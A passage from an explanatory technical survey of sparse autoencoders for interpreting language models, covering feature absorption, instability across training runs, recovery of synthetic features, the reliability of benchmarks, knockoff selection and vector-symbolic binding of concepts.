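In the two-number example, suppose the smallest group contains only "the Americas", with the direction (1, 0). If this latent is inactive on a text about Mexico, the smallest group rebuilds nothing and the squared error is 2. If it is active at 1, the error is 1. Absorption therefore now increases the error, because the smallest group doesn't include the specific latent that would make up for the inactive general one.

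The method worked in a simulation where specific features always came with a general one. The Matryoshka autoencoder kept the general latent active, while an ordinary autoencoder turned it off. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders had less absorption and composition than the alternatives, but slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which builds on the method, concludes that it "does not fully resolve" the faults of sparse autoencoders.

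### Different latents from the same data

If an autoencoder found the features the model really uses, training it again should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random numbers that training starts from. They paired each latent in one run with a latent in the other to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the dictionary's. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

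When an autoencoder with 131,000 latents was trained repeatedly on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared between runs. For a smaller autoencoder trained on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in no other. Autoencoders with more latents overlapped less between runs, and longer training increased the overlap. The newer TopK autoencoders were less stable than those with an L1 penalty.

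The unshared latents had lower label scores on average than the shared ones, but some scored very well, so they are not just noise. One latent, labelled as definite articles and other words common in legal language, scored 0.91. Its closest partner in the other run was a poorly scoring latent for punctuation and short connecting words. A single run can therefore miss concepts that another run finds, so failing to find a latent for a concept is only weak evidence that the model lacks that concept.

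Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a full list of the features the model uses. A milder interpretation is that the runs find the same information but divide it differently. Ghosh and colleagues, whose study comes next, cite a 2026 paper that gives this some support. In that paper, the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction and together covered much the same parts of the activation space from run to run. This doesn't make it much safer to draw conclusions from one particular latent.

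### Does more data help?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using three language models and four types of autoencoder. The table shows the percentage of latents that matched the reference on Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and the dictionary both matched the same latent in the reference, and "shared" also requires a cosine similarity above 0.7.

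| Tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| 25 million | 83.1 | 41.1 | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 | 83.5 | 28.9 |

More data clearly makes the latents more reproducible, but it improves the usual measures of quality much less. Neither absorption nor label scores improved steadily with more data. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, when most of the latents were still changing, so someone who looked only at reconstruction would wrongly think that training was nearly finished.

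Having the same partner doesn't mean much by itself. In one pair with medium similarity, the latent from the small run was about cancer and other medical topics, but its partner in the reference was about mathematical expressions and code.

The shared figures may also be higher than they would be for fully independent runs. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the latents have the same index number in both autoencoders. With thousands of latents, this is very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random values. If they did, the table shows the effect of data alone, and different starting values would probably reduce the overlap further.

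### Which autoencoders are available?

Training autoencoders for every layer of a large model is expensive, so most researchers use published collections. Many are on the website Neuronpedia, where, as *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) describes, each latent comes with its direction, the tokens that activate it most and a machine-written explanation. The main collections for recent models are these:

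| Collection | Language models | Type | Latents per autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35 billion parameters | TopK | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (announced June 2026) | Instruction-tuned Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | JumpReLU | 16,000 or 65,000 |

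Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer and has versions for both the base and the instruction-tuned models. It includes some autoencoders trained from several random starting points, so users can check whether a latent reappears. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team that built it writes that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". Anthropic still uses SAEs to investigate worrying behaviour in its models, according to Der and colleagues.

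Users also need to know how the makers prepared the activations. A few activations, especially at the first token of a text, are so large that they dominate the reconstruction error, so *Qwen-Scope* left them out of training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the exact cut-off is not public. When that study kept all the activations at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the unexplained variance was 1.02, slightly worse than always guessing the average activation. For Llama Scope, an older collection for Llama 3.1 8B, the latents missed between 32% and 42% of the variance.

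## Do sparse autoencoders recover concepts that are known in advance?

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries, and for a real language model nobody knows which dictionary is closer to the model's true features. Researchers therefore also train autoencoders on synthetic vectors that they build from known features.

### Planting features and looking for them

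The true features are random directions, and each training vector is a sum of a few of them at various strengths. The autoencoder trains only on these vectors, and the researcher then compares the dictionary it learned with the true directions.

Korznikov and colleagues ran this test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, of which 20 were active in an average vector. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so they had exactly the right size. For each true direction $f_i$, the researchers looked for the most similar direction $d_j$ in the dictionary:

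$$\text{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

This score is a cosine similarity, so a value of 1 means that some latent points in exactly the same direction as the feature. Even random directions score above zero: among 3,200 of them in 100 dimensions, the one nearest to a given feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it.

In one version of the test, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common features occurred in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which is closer to the long-tailed frequencies that researchers see in practice.

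| Feature frequencies | Explained variance of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Features these three recovered | Features TopK recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | about 0.67 | almost none | 99.9% |
| Long-tailed | about 0.71 | 7–9% | 43% |

When the features were equally frequent, only 3 of the 3,200 had a cosine above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. This autoencoder would have seemed reasonably good from its explained variance alone.

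It isn't clear why TopK did so much better. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its hard limit on the number of active latents leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. But the limit doesn't match the data any better, since the number of active features varies from vector to vector. The advantage also didn't carry over to real activations, where TopK autoencoders with random parts did about as well as fully trained ones.

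### How a wrong dictionary can rebuild the vectors

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without recovering the true features. On the clock face from earlier, the true features point to twelve ("Mexico"), four ("past tense") and eight ("music"). An autoencoder that instead learns directions pointing to two, six and ten can still reconstruct the activations by combining those directions, although none of them matches a true feature.

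When "Mexico" is active alone, the latents at ten and two rebuild it perfectly, because two arrows of length 1 at those positions add up to an arrow of length 1 at twelve. When "Mexico" and "past tense" are both active, their sum points to two o'clock, and the latent at two rebuilds it. The wrong dictionary therefore has an explained variance of 1, although every true feature is 60 degrees from the nearest latent, so recovery is only 0.5.

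Sparsity decides between the two dictionaries only if the features are rare enough:

| Active features | Latents needed with the true dictionary | Latents needed with the wrong dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2 |
| Two | 2 | 1 |

If most vectors have only one active feature, the true dictionary uses fewer latents on average than the wrong one. If one and two active features are equally common, both use the same number on average. If most vectors have two active features, the wrong dictionary is sparser, so training would favour it.

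Korznikov and colleagues say their result is expected from older mathematical work on dictionary learning. Finding the best dictionary is computationally intractable in general, and under weak assumptions the data don't determine a unique one. So full recovery needs strong assumptions about the data, such as very sparse features, and a training method that finds the right solution among many that reconstruct the data well.

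Long-tailed frequencies add another problem, because a rarely active feature contributes very little to the reconstruction error. In this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all the times a feature is active. An autoencoder can learn these, ignore the rest, and still explain most of the variance. This is roughly what happened, since almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is worse than missing features at random if the goal is to find a rare concept such as deception.

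### Finding a direction and reading it

The recovery score also doesn't measure whether a latent is active at the right times, which even an autoencoder with a perfect dictionary could get wrong.

Suppose the encoder measures each feature by taking the dot product with its true direction, and every active feature has strength 1. In 100 dimensions, interference from 20 active features shifts every reading by about ±0.45. Active features have an average reading of 1, so about 10 of the 20 have readings above 1. About one in 80 of the 3,180 inactive features does too, or about 40 in total, so most of the features with readings above 1 would be false positives.

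An encoder that works in one step cannot always find the right mixture of features, even when a slower algorithm that considers the features together could. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites a 2025 theoretical paper by O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt on this limitation. Because of it, an autoencoder can learn all the right directions and still misidentify which features are active.

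### A larger test with related features

Korznikov and colleagues used features that were independent of one another, unlike real concepts. A text about Mexico is always also about the Americas, and it is more likely than average to mention tequila. *SynthSAEBench* includes such relations in its artificial data, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time.

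Two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees. A feature can be active only if its parent, a more general feature, is active. Features with the same parent are mutually exclusive, as "Mexico" and "Chile" might be in a simplified world. A feature also tends to be stronger when its parent is stronger. Some features tend to occur together, and feature frequencies follow a long-tailed distribution, like word frequencies.

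The benchmark has two main scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarities:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |d_j \cdot f_i|,$$

where $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of true features, and all directions have length 1. Because the pairing is one-to-one, ten latents that copy the same feature can't all get credit for it. The other is the average F1 score of the latents, with each latent treated as a detector for the feature its direction matches best.

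Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each. The Matryoshka type scored best at both recovering the features' directions and detecting the features, despite poor reconstruction, but its F1 score peaked at about 0.88. Supervised linear probes reached an F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because the researchers gave them labels and tuned a threshold for each feature. Still, a linear readout can detect these features almost perfectly, so the autoencoders fail to extract information that is present.

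Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision, the same trade-off that appeared in the spelling test of autoencoders for a real model.

The Matching Pursuit autoencoder failed in the most informative way. It picks one latent at a time, subtracts that latent's contribution from the activation, and picks the next to fit what remains. This flexible procedure gave the best reconstruction of the five types but poor recovery scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. The more the features overlapped, the more easily it could reconstruct the activation from the wrong latents. A better method of choosing latents therefore improves recovery only if the dictionary is right.

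The ranking of the types is less certain than these results suggest. Korznikov and colleagues also ran four types on this benchmark, using the settings from their own experiment, and Matryoshka came last. With a target of 20 active latents, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.309 for Matryoshka and 0.644 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK, modified Matryoshka's training loss to reduce dead latents, and paired features with latents one-to-one when scoring similarity. Any of these differences could have affected the ranking. Both studies found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery, but they don't establish which autoencoder to use.

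### How realistic are the invented features?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched some properties of the data to real models. The vectors have about the same length as activations in layer 10 of Pythia-160M. They measured crowding by averaging each feature's largest cosine similarity with any other feature, which gave about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would be similarly crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The same measure is about 0.36 for the 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions.

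This makes the smaller experiment unrealistically hard in one respect. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, since most of their autoencoders failed even with independent features. But a real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so its features need not interfere as much. In *SynthSAEBench*, the dot-product encoder described above would hardly ever read an inactive feature at full strength.

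The benchmark also reproduces several patterns that researchers had found in autoencoders for language models, including the gap between autoencoders and supervised probes and the similar performance of BatchTopK and JumpReLU. This is encouraging, but the patterns could have different causes in a real model. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are related, or whether they are all directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and warn of "unknown unknowns".

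They conclude that the main obstacle is the autoencoders and their training, not the assumption that features are directions. The claim that the autoencoders and their training are a problem is well supported, because the autoencoders fail even when that assumption is true by design. But the assumption may also be false in real models, which would be an additional problem.

### Autoencoders with random parts

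Researchers can't compare a dictionary with the true features of real activations, so they use indirect tests. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects many of these tests. Sparse probing, for example, selects the latent whose average value differs most between texts with and without a concept, then measures how well a classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone.

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an autoencoder needs to have learned its features to do well on such tests. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, keeping one part at or near its random starting values and training the rest as usual. In the first version they froze the dictionary, and in the second they froze the encoder's directions. In the third, the dictionary could change slightly, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

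Besides the label scores mentioned earlier (0.87 against 0.90), the best of these baselines came close to the fully trained autoencoders on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a thing without altering others. However, no single baseline achieved all of this. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

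| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Nearly fixed dictionary | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Fixed dictionary | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The version that matches the trained autoencoder at editing is clearly worse at probing, and the version that comes closest at probing is much worse at editing. The trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons for probing with one latent and in 20 of the 30 for editing. "Match" therefore overstates the overall result, although the gaps are small enough to be worrying.

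It also matters which part of the autoencoder was random. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the dictionary of a published Gemma Scope autoencoder, so that every latent had another latent's direction. Chanin also built a version with random weights throughout and the same average number of active latents.

| Test | Original | Shuffled dictionary | Random weights |
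|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the dictionary did not change the probing results or the labels, because both tests depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. An autoencoder with a fixed random dictionary still has a trained encoder, so good scores on these two tests are expected. The version with a fixed encoder is the more relevant baseline for these tests. It did worse, and only about 30% of its latents had labels with an accuracy above 0.7.

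The nearly fixed dictionary's editing score may partly reflect learning, because a direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in 2,304 dimensions, there is practically no chance that any latent starts close enough to a given feature to reach its exact direction. This rules out recovering the feature, but not learning a substantial component along it. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a component of about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681. The learned component therefore can't explain the whole result, and a good editing score remains weak evidence that the dictionary contains the true features.

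### A task on which random features do badly

Learned latents have a clearer advantage in matching items that mean the same thing in different systems, such as a theorem written for two proof checkers or a term in Chinese and English. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders for this task.

They ran each item through Gemma-2-9B and averaged the latents' values over its tokens. They then multiplied each latent's value by a weight that depends on how rare the latent is,

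$$\text{weight}_j = \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+n_j}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $n_j$ is the number of items on which latent $j$ is active. The candidate whose weighted values had the highest cosine similarity with those of the original item was the predicted match.

For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a random encoder with the same number of latents and almost the same average number of active ones. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

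| Task | Raw activations | Random latents, weighted | Learned latents, unweighted | Learned latents, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems, Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Theorems, Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Terms, Chinese to English | 0.650 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Categories, NELL to DBpedia | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.976 |

With weighting, the learned latents were significantly better than the random ones in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. Without weighting, they did worse than unweighted random latents on several tasks, including matching Chinese, Russian and Arabic terms with English ones. A few latents that are active on nearly everything caused this. One of them, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", was among the five largest contributors to 99% of the correct matches made without weighting.

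For one Chinese term for a fee, weighting moved the correct English term from 40th to first in the ranking. The notation latent contributed 53% of the similarity between the two terms before weighting, while a latent for fees and payments contributed 88% afterward.

This is consistent with the results with partly random autoencoders, because Yang and colleagues left their random encoder completely untrained, whereas Korznikov and colleagues trained everything except the part they held fixed. Yang and colleagues' random encoder was also an imperfect match for the learned one, since half the tokens activated 50 or fewer of its latents even though the average was about 123. Still, the large gaps on theorems and foreign terms are good evidence that training puts useful information into the latents. They don't show whether each latent corresponds to one feature of the model, because many imperfect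 latents can together produce a good match. For theorems, half of the similarity was typically spread over 15 to 21 latents.

### How reliable are the tests themselves?

If a test gives similar scores to trained and partly random autoencoders, the autoencoders may be similar or the test may be poor at telling them apart. Chanin's audit examined six of the measures in SAEBench for this reason. Two of them turned out to be unreliable at their standard settings:

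- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance where every doctor is a man. It measures how much of the bias disappears after one removes the latents most associated with gender.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for detecting one profession. A good autoencoder should lose the ability to detect that profession but not others.

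Chanin first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The last column shows how much the scores of two autoencoders, each tested once, must differ for 95% confidence that one is better.

| Test | Average score | Variation between seeds | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
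| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

By this standard, the gap of 0.03 between Korznikov and colleagues' trained and partly random autoencoders in sparse probing with one latent would be too small to interpret from one run of each. They averaged over three training runs, which helps, but the test is still imprecise for differences of this size.

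Chanin then followed four autoencoders through training. A sensible score should rise as an autoencoder learns. When he removed the 500 most relevant latents, both SCR and TPP fell during training. At the standard setting of 10 latents, TPP rose, but SCR still fell for two of the four autoencoders.

For the third check, he trained 35 autoencoders on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* and compared their test scores with their MCC, which measures how well they recovered the true directions. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that the test ranks the autoencoders in the same order as MCC, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

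| Test | Correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features, 1 / 4 / 16 latents | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| TPP, 10 / 100 / 500 latents removed | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| SCR, 10 / 100 / 500 latents removed | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

Chanin also constructed a perfect autoencoder, whose dictionary consists of the 4,096 most common true directions and whose latents always have the correct values. At the standard setting, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Chanin recommends using neither SCR nor TPP.

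Sparse probing did much better, but many of its scores were close to the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly all the trained autoencoders detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An autoencoder can therefore score highly on probing without having found the right directions. Chanin couldn't check label accuracy or causal editing in this way, because both need real text and the artificial features have none.

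Even the better tests often fail to detect the small differences that matter most to people who design autoencoders. Chanin compared four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder, each trained from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On sparse probing with one latent, a different version scored best from each starting point. Because an autoencoder can reconstruct well but recover concepts poorly, designers have few trustworthy ways to tell whether a small change is an improvement.

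### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

Most users want only the latents that relate to one concept, with few false matches among them, and don't need a complete dictionary. Chance matches are a serious problem because there are so many candidates. If someone tests 65,000 unrelated latents for a link with deception, and each test has a 1% false alarm rate, about 650 will appear related.

The knockoff method, which statisticians developed for problems such as finding the genetic variants related to a disease, can limit the share of false discoveries. For every latent, the researcher creates an artificial copy, called its knockoff, without looking at the labels. The copies must imitate the originals so closely that swapping any latent with its knockoff leaves the statistical pattern of the whole set unchanged. The researcher then trains one classifier on the originals and the knockoffs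 together and calculates

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its weight on the knockoff.

If a latent tells us nothing about the label beyond what the other latents do, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. A useful latent should have a large positive value. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are false. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen level $q$, the researcher uses the lowest threshold $t$ for which

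$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\left(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\right)} \le q,$$

and keeps the latents with $W_j \ge t$. The symbol # means "the number of". If 40 latents lie above the threshold and 3 lie below its negative, the ratio is 4/40, so the researcher can report the 40 latents with an expected false share of at most 10%.

Good knockoffs are hard to make because most latents are zero on most tokens, and many tend to be active together. If the knockoffs don't reproduce these patterns, the classifier may give the originals more weight for reasons unrelated to the label, and the guarantee fails. The method also doesn't limit how many relevant latents the researcher misses. For example, if two latents are near-duplicates, each adds little beyond the other, so the method may select neither.

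Also, a "true" discovery here is only a latent that helps predict the label. A latent from an autoencoder with a random dictionary can qualify, because the encoder may still have learned to detect something relevant. A latent that tracks a flaw in the data can qualify too. If all the deceptive texts came from one website, for example, a latent that detects that site's layout would count.

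## How can one vector hold several concepts and the links between them?

A decoder can find "Mexico" and "peso" in an activation without finding that the peso is Mexico's currency. Cognitive scientists call the task of recording such links the binding problem, and simply adding the concepts' vectors together cannot solve it.

A rule can compute a vector for any pair of concepts, such as "Mexico with peso", from the vectors of its two members. The alternative is to give every pair its own direction, but the 2,996 concepts in the decoder of Bronzini and colleagues can form almost 4.5 million pairs, and the direction for a new pair would be unrelated to those of its parts.

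### From tensor products to vectors of fixed size

Paul Smolensky proposed such a rule in 1990, the tensor product. He is also one of the authors of a recent test of it on language models, which McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. The rule pairs each element, called a filler, with its position, called a role. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, one multiplies every entry of $f$ by every entry of $r$, which gives a table of numbers. The tables for all the pairs are then added up:

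$$T = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top.$$

We can find the subject by multiplying $T$ by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the other roles. The result is exactly the vector for "cats", as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

The drawback is size, since two vectors of 4,096 numbers produce a table of almost 17 million, and binding that table to another such vector multiplies the size by 4,096 again. In *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Gayler describes a family of schemes, due to Plate, Kanerva, Gayler and others, that compress the table to the length of the original vectors, so a bound pair can become part of a larger structure without taking up more room. Plate's scheme adds up the entries of the table along its diagonals, while Gayler's keeps only the main diagonal. Because the table has been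 compressed, unbinding usually returns the right vector plus noise. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020) tested eleven versions in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, partly to measure this noise.

### Multiply, add, permute

Bronzini and colleagues use a version of Gayler's scheme, multiply-add-permute, in which every vector entry is +1 or −1. The codebook sets each entry of a concept's vector by a coin toss, so the vector for "Mexico" is no more similar to the one for "Mexican" than to the one for "krone".

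Binding multiplies two vectors entry by entry, written $\odot$. Bundling adds up several vectors and keeps only the sign of each entry. Unbinding is a second multiplication, which works because every entry squared is 1:

$$\phi_{\text{Mexico}} \odot (\phi_{\text{Mexico}} \odot \phi_{\text{peso}}) = \phi_{\text{peso}}.$$

Here is the whole procedure with eight entries, where + stands for +1 and − for −1:

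| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| Denmark | + + + + − − − − |
| krone | + − + − + − + − |
| Mexico | + + − − + + − − |
| peso | + + + − − + + + |
| Denmark ⊙ krone | + − + − − + − + |
| Mexico ⊙ peso | + + − + − + − − |
| Sum of the two pairs | 2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 2, −2, 0 |
| Bundle (signs, with coin tosses for the zeros) | + − + + − + − − |
| Bundle ⊙ Mexico | + − − − − + + + |

The last row matches "peso" in six of eight entries and differs in two, so its cosine with "peso" is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. Its cosine is 0 with "krone" and "Mexico", and −0.5 with "Denmark". "Peso" is the best match, so the procedure has recovered Mexico's currency. If the bundle had paired Mexico with krone instead, the same step would have given "krone".

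Multiplication ignores order, as *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) notes. This doesn't matter when pairing a country with its currency, but "doctor ⊙ nurse" is the same vector whether the doctor treats the nurse or the nurse treats the doctor. To preserve the difference, one can bind each word to a role vector, or rotate the entries of one vector by one place before multiplying, which is the "permute" in the scheme's name.

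Gayler points out that bundling "little ⊙ star" with "red ⊙ star" is also ambiguous, because the result is the same for one little red star as for two stars, one little and one red. Gayler resolves this by giving each object its own identity vector, computed by permuting the object's description.

### Chance matches

The cosine of −0.5 with "Denmark" is an accident of having so few entries. For two random codebook vectors $a$ and $b$ with $D$ entries, the cosine is

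$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i b_i.$$

Each product is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average over $D$ entries is around 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$. The standard deviation is 0.35 for eight entries and about 0.016 for the 4,096 that Bronzini and colleagues use. They measured 0 ± 0.02 in their codebook.

When a decoder compares a random vector with all 2,996 concepts, the best match typically scores about 0.06. Bronzini and colleagues count a concept as present if it scores above 0.1, which is 6.4 standard deviations from zero. A random vector would pass this threshold for at least one concept about once in four million tries.

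The threshold filters out random noise, but a trained decoder's mistakes are not random, so they can still pass it. Suppose a decoder trained to minimize squared error has narrowed Mexico's currency down to five equally likely candidates. Its best output is the average of the five possible bundles. After unbinding with "Mexico", each of the five currencies has a cosine of about 0.18, so all five pass the threshold.

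### How many pairs fit in one vector?

Adding more pairs makes each one harder to detect. The sum of $k$ nearly orthogonal vectors of equal length has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each of them, which is 0.71 for two pairs.

The sign step lowers the cosine further. With two pairs, each entry of the sum is 2, 0 or −2, and half the entries are 0 because the pairs have opposite signs there. If each zero is replaced with 1 or −1 at random, the bundle matches a given pair wherever the two pairs match and at half of the remaining entries. That is three quarters of all entries, so the cosine is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. For large $k$, the cosine after the sign step is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi k)}$.

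| Pairs in the bundle | Cosine before the sign step | Cosine after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

A decoder would find nearly all the pairs in a vector that holds up to about 30. With 64 pairs, the average cosine is at the threshold, so the decoder would miss about half of them. An analogy prompt needs only two pairs, so capacity isn't a concern there.

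Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, prove how this scales. To test reliably which pairs are in a bundle, it is enough for the number of entries to grow in proportion to

$$n \log(d/\delta),$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs in the bundle, $d$ the number of possible items and $\delta$ the accepted probability of failure. Doubling the number of pairs therefore requires about twice as many entries, but doubling the list of possible items requires only slightly more.

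It also matters when one takes the sign. If one adds vectors one at a time and takes the sign after each addition, the first vector's cosine with the result halves each time. After four additions it is 0.06, which is below the threshold. If one instead adds the same five vectors together and takes the sign once, it is 0.38.

### The rule for ties

Half the entries in a bundle of two pairs are ties, which sum to zero, so the rule for settling them matters a lot. Clarkson and colleagues use coin tosses in their definition. A programmer might instead set every zero to −1. The cosine with each pair would still be 0.5, so retrieval would still work. But an entry would be +1 only where both pairs have +1, which happens a quarter of the time. Three quarters of the entries in every bundle would therefore be −1, whatever the concepts.

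A decoder can exploit this by ignoring its input and outputting −1 everywhere, which gets 75% of the entries right and gives a cosine of 0.5 with every target. If the target entries were fair coin tosses, the same output would have a cosine of about 0.

Something like this seems to have happened in a control run by Bronzini and colleagues. When they shuffled the activations, the decoder's outputs were nearly constant, at about −0.88, and still had cosines of around 0.5 with the targets. A rule that sends ties to −1 would explain both numbers, because it would give the targets more −1s than +1s. With equal numbers of each, the best outputs for a decoder without useful input would be near 0. Bronzini and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a decoder with no signal, which is the right baseline for comparing whole vectors.

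The score for a single concept is less affected. Unbinding a vector of −1s with "Mexico" gives the exact opposite of the "Mexico" vector, which has a cosine of about 0 with "peso". Sending ties to +1 would be worse, because every bundle would then resemble a vector of +1s, and unbinding it with "Mexico" would return "Mexico" as strongly as "peso".

### Do language models bind concepts this way?

Language models bind concepts, but the best-supported mechanism adds vectors instead of multiplying them. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA 30B short texts in which, for example, Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand. They hypothesized that the model adds one tag, which they call a binding ID vector, to the activations of "Alice" and "France", and a different one to those of "Bob" and "Thailand".

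Feng and Steinhardt tested this by estimating the difference between the two tags from many texts and using it to swap the tags on the two countries. Accuracy on questions about where each person lives fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect, and swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses tags in this task, though Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which it uses a different mechanism.

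Added tags work only because the concepts are on separate tokens. If all four concepts and their tags were in one sum, nothing would show which tag belonged to which concept. With separate tokens, attention can find the token with the matching tag and copy its content. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2025) interprets attention in general as a soft form of unbinding, but offers no experiments. Dhayalkar acknowledges that the analogy weakens when attention spreads over many tokens or when the vectors it compares overlap.

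The last token may therefore hold a pointer to a pair rather than the pair itself. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that part of the activation encodes the order in which a text mentions things, and that changing that part affects binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined this at the last token of questions about lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They copied the last token's activation from one prompt into another, and designed the prompts so that the pair's position, the name in the question and the answer itself each pointed to a different item.

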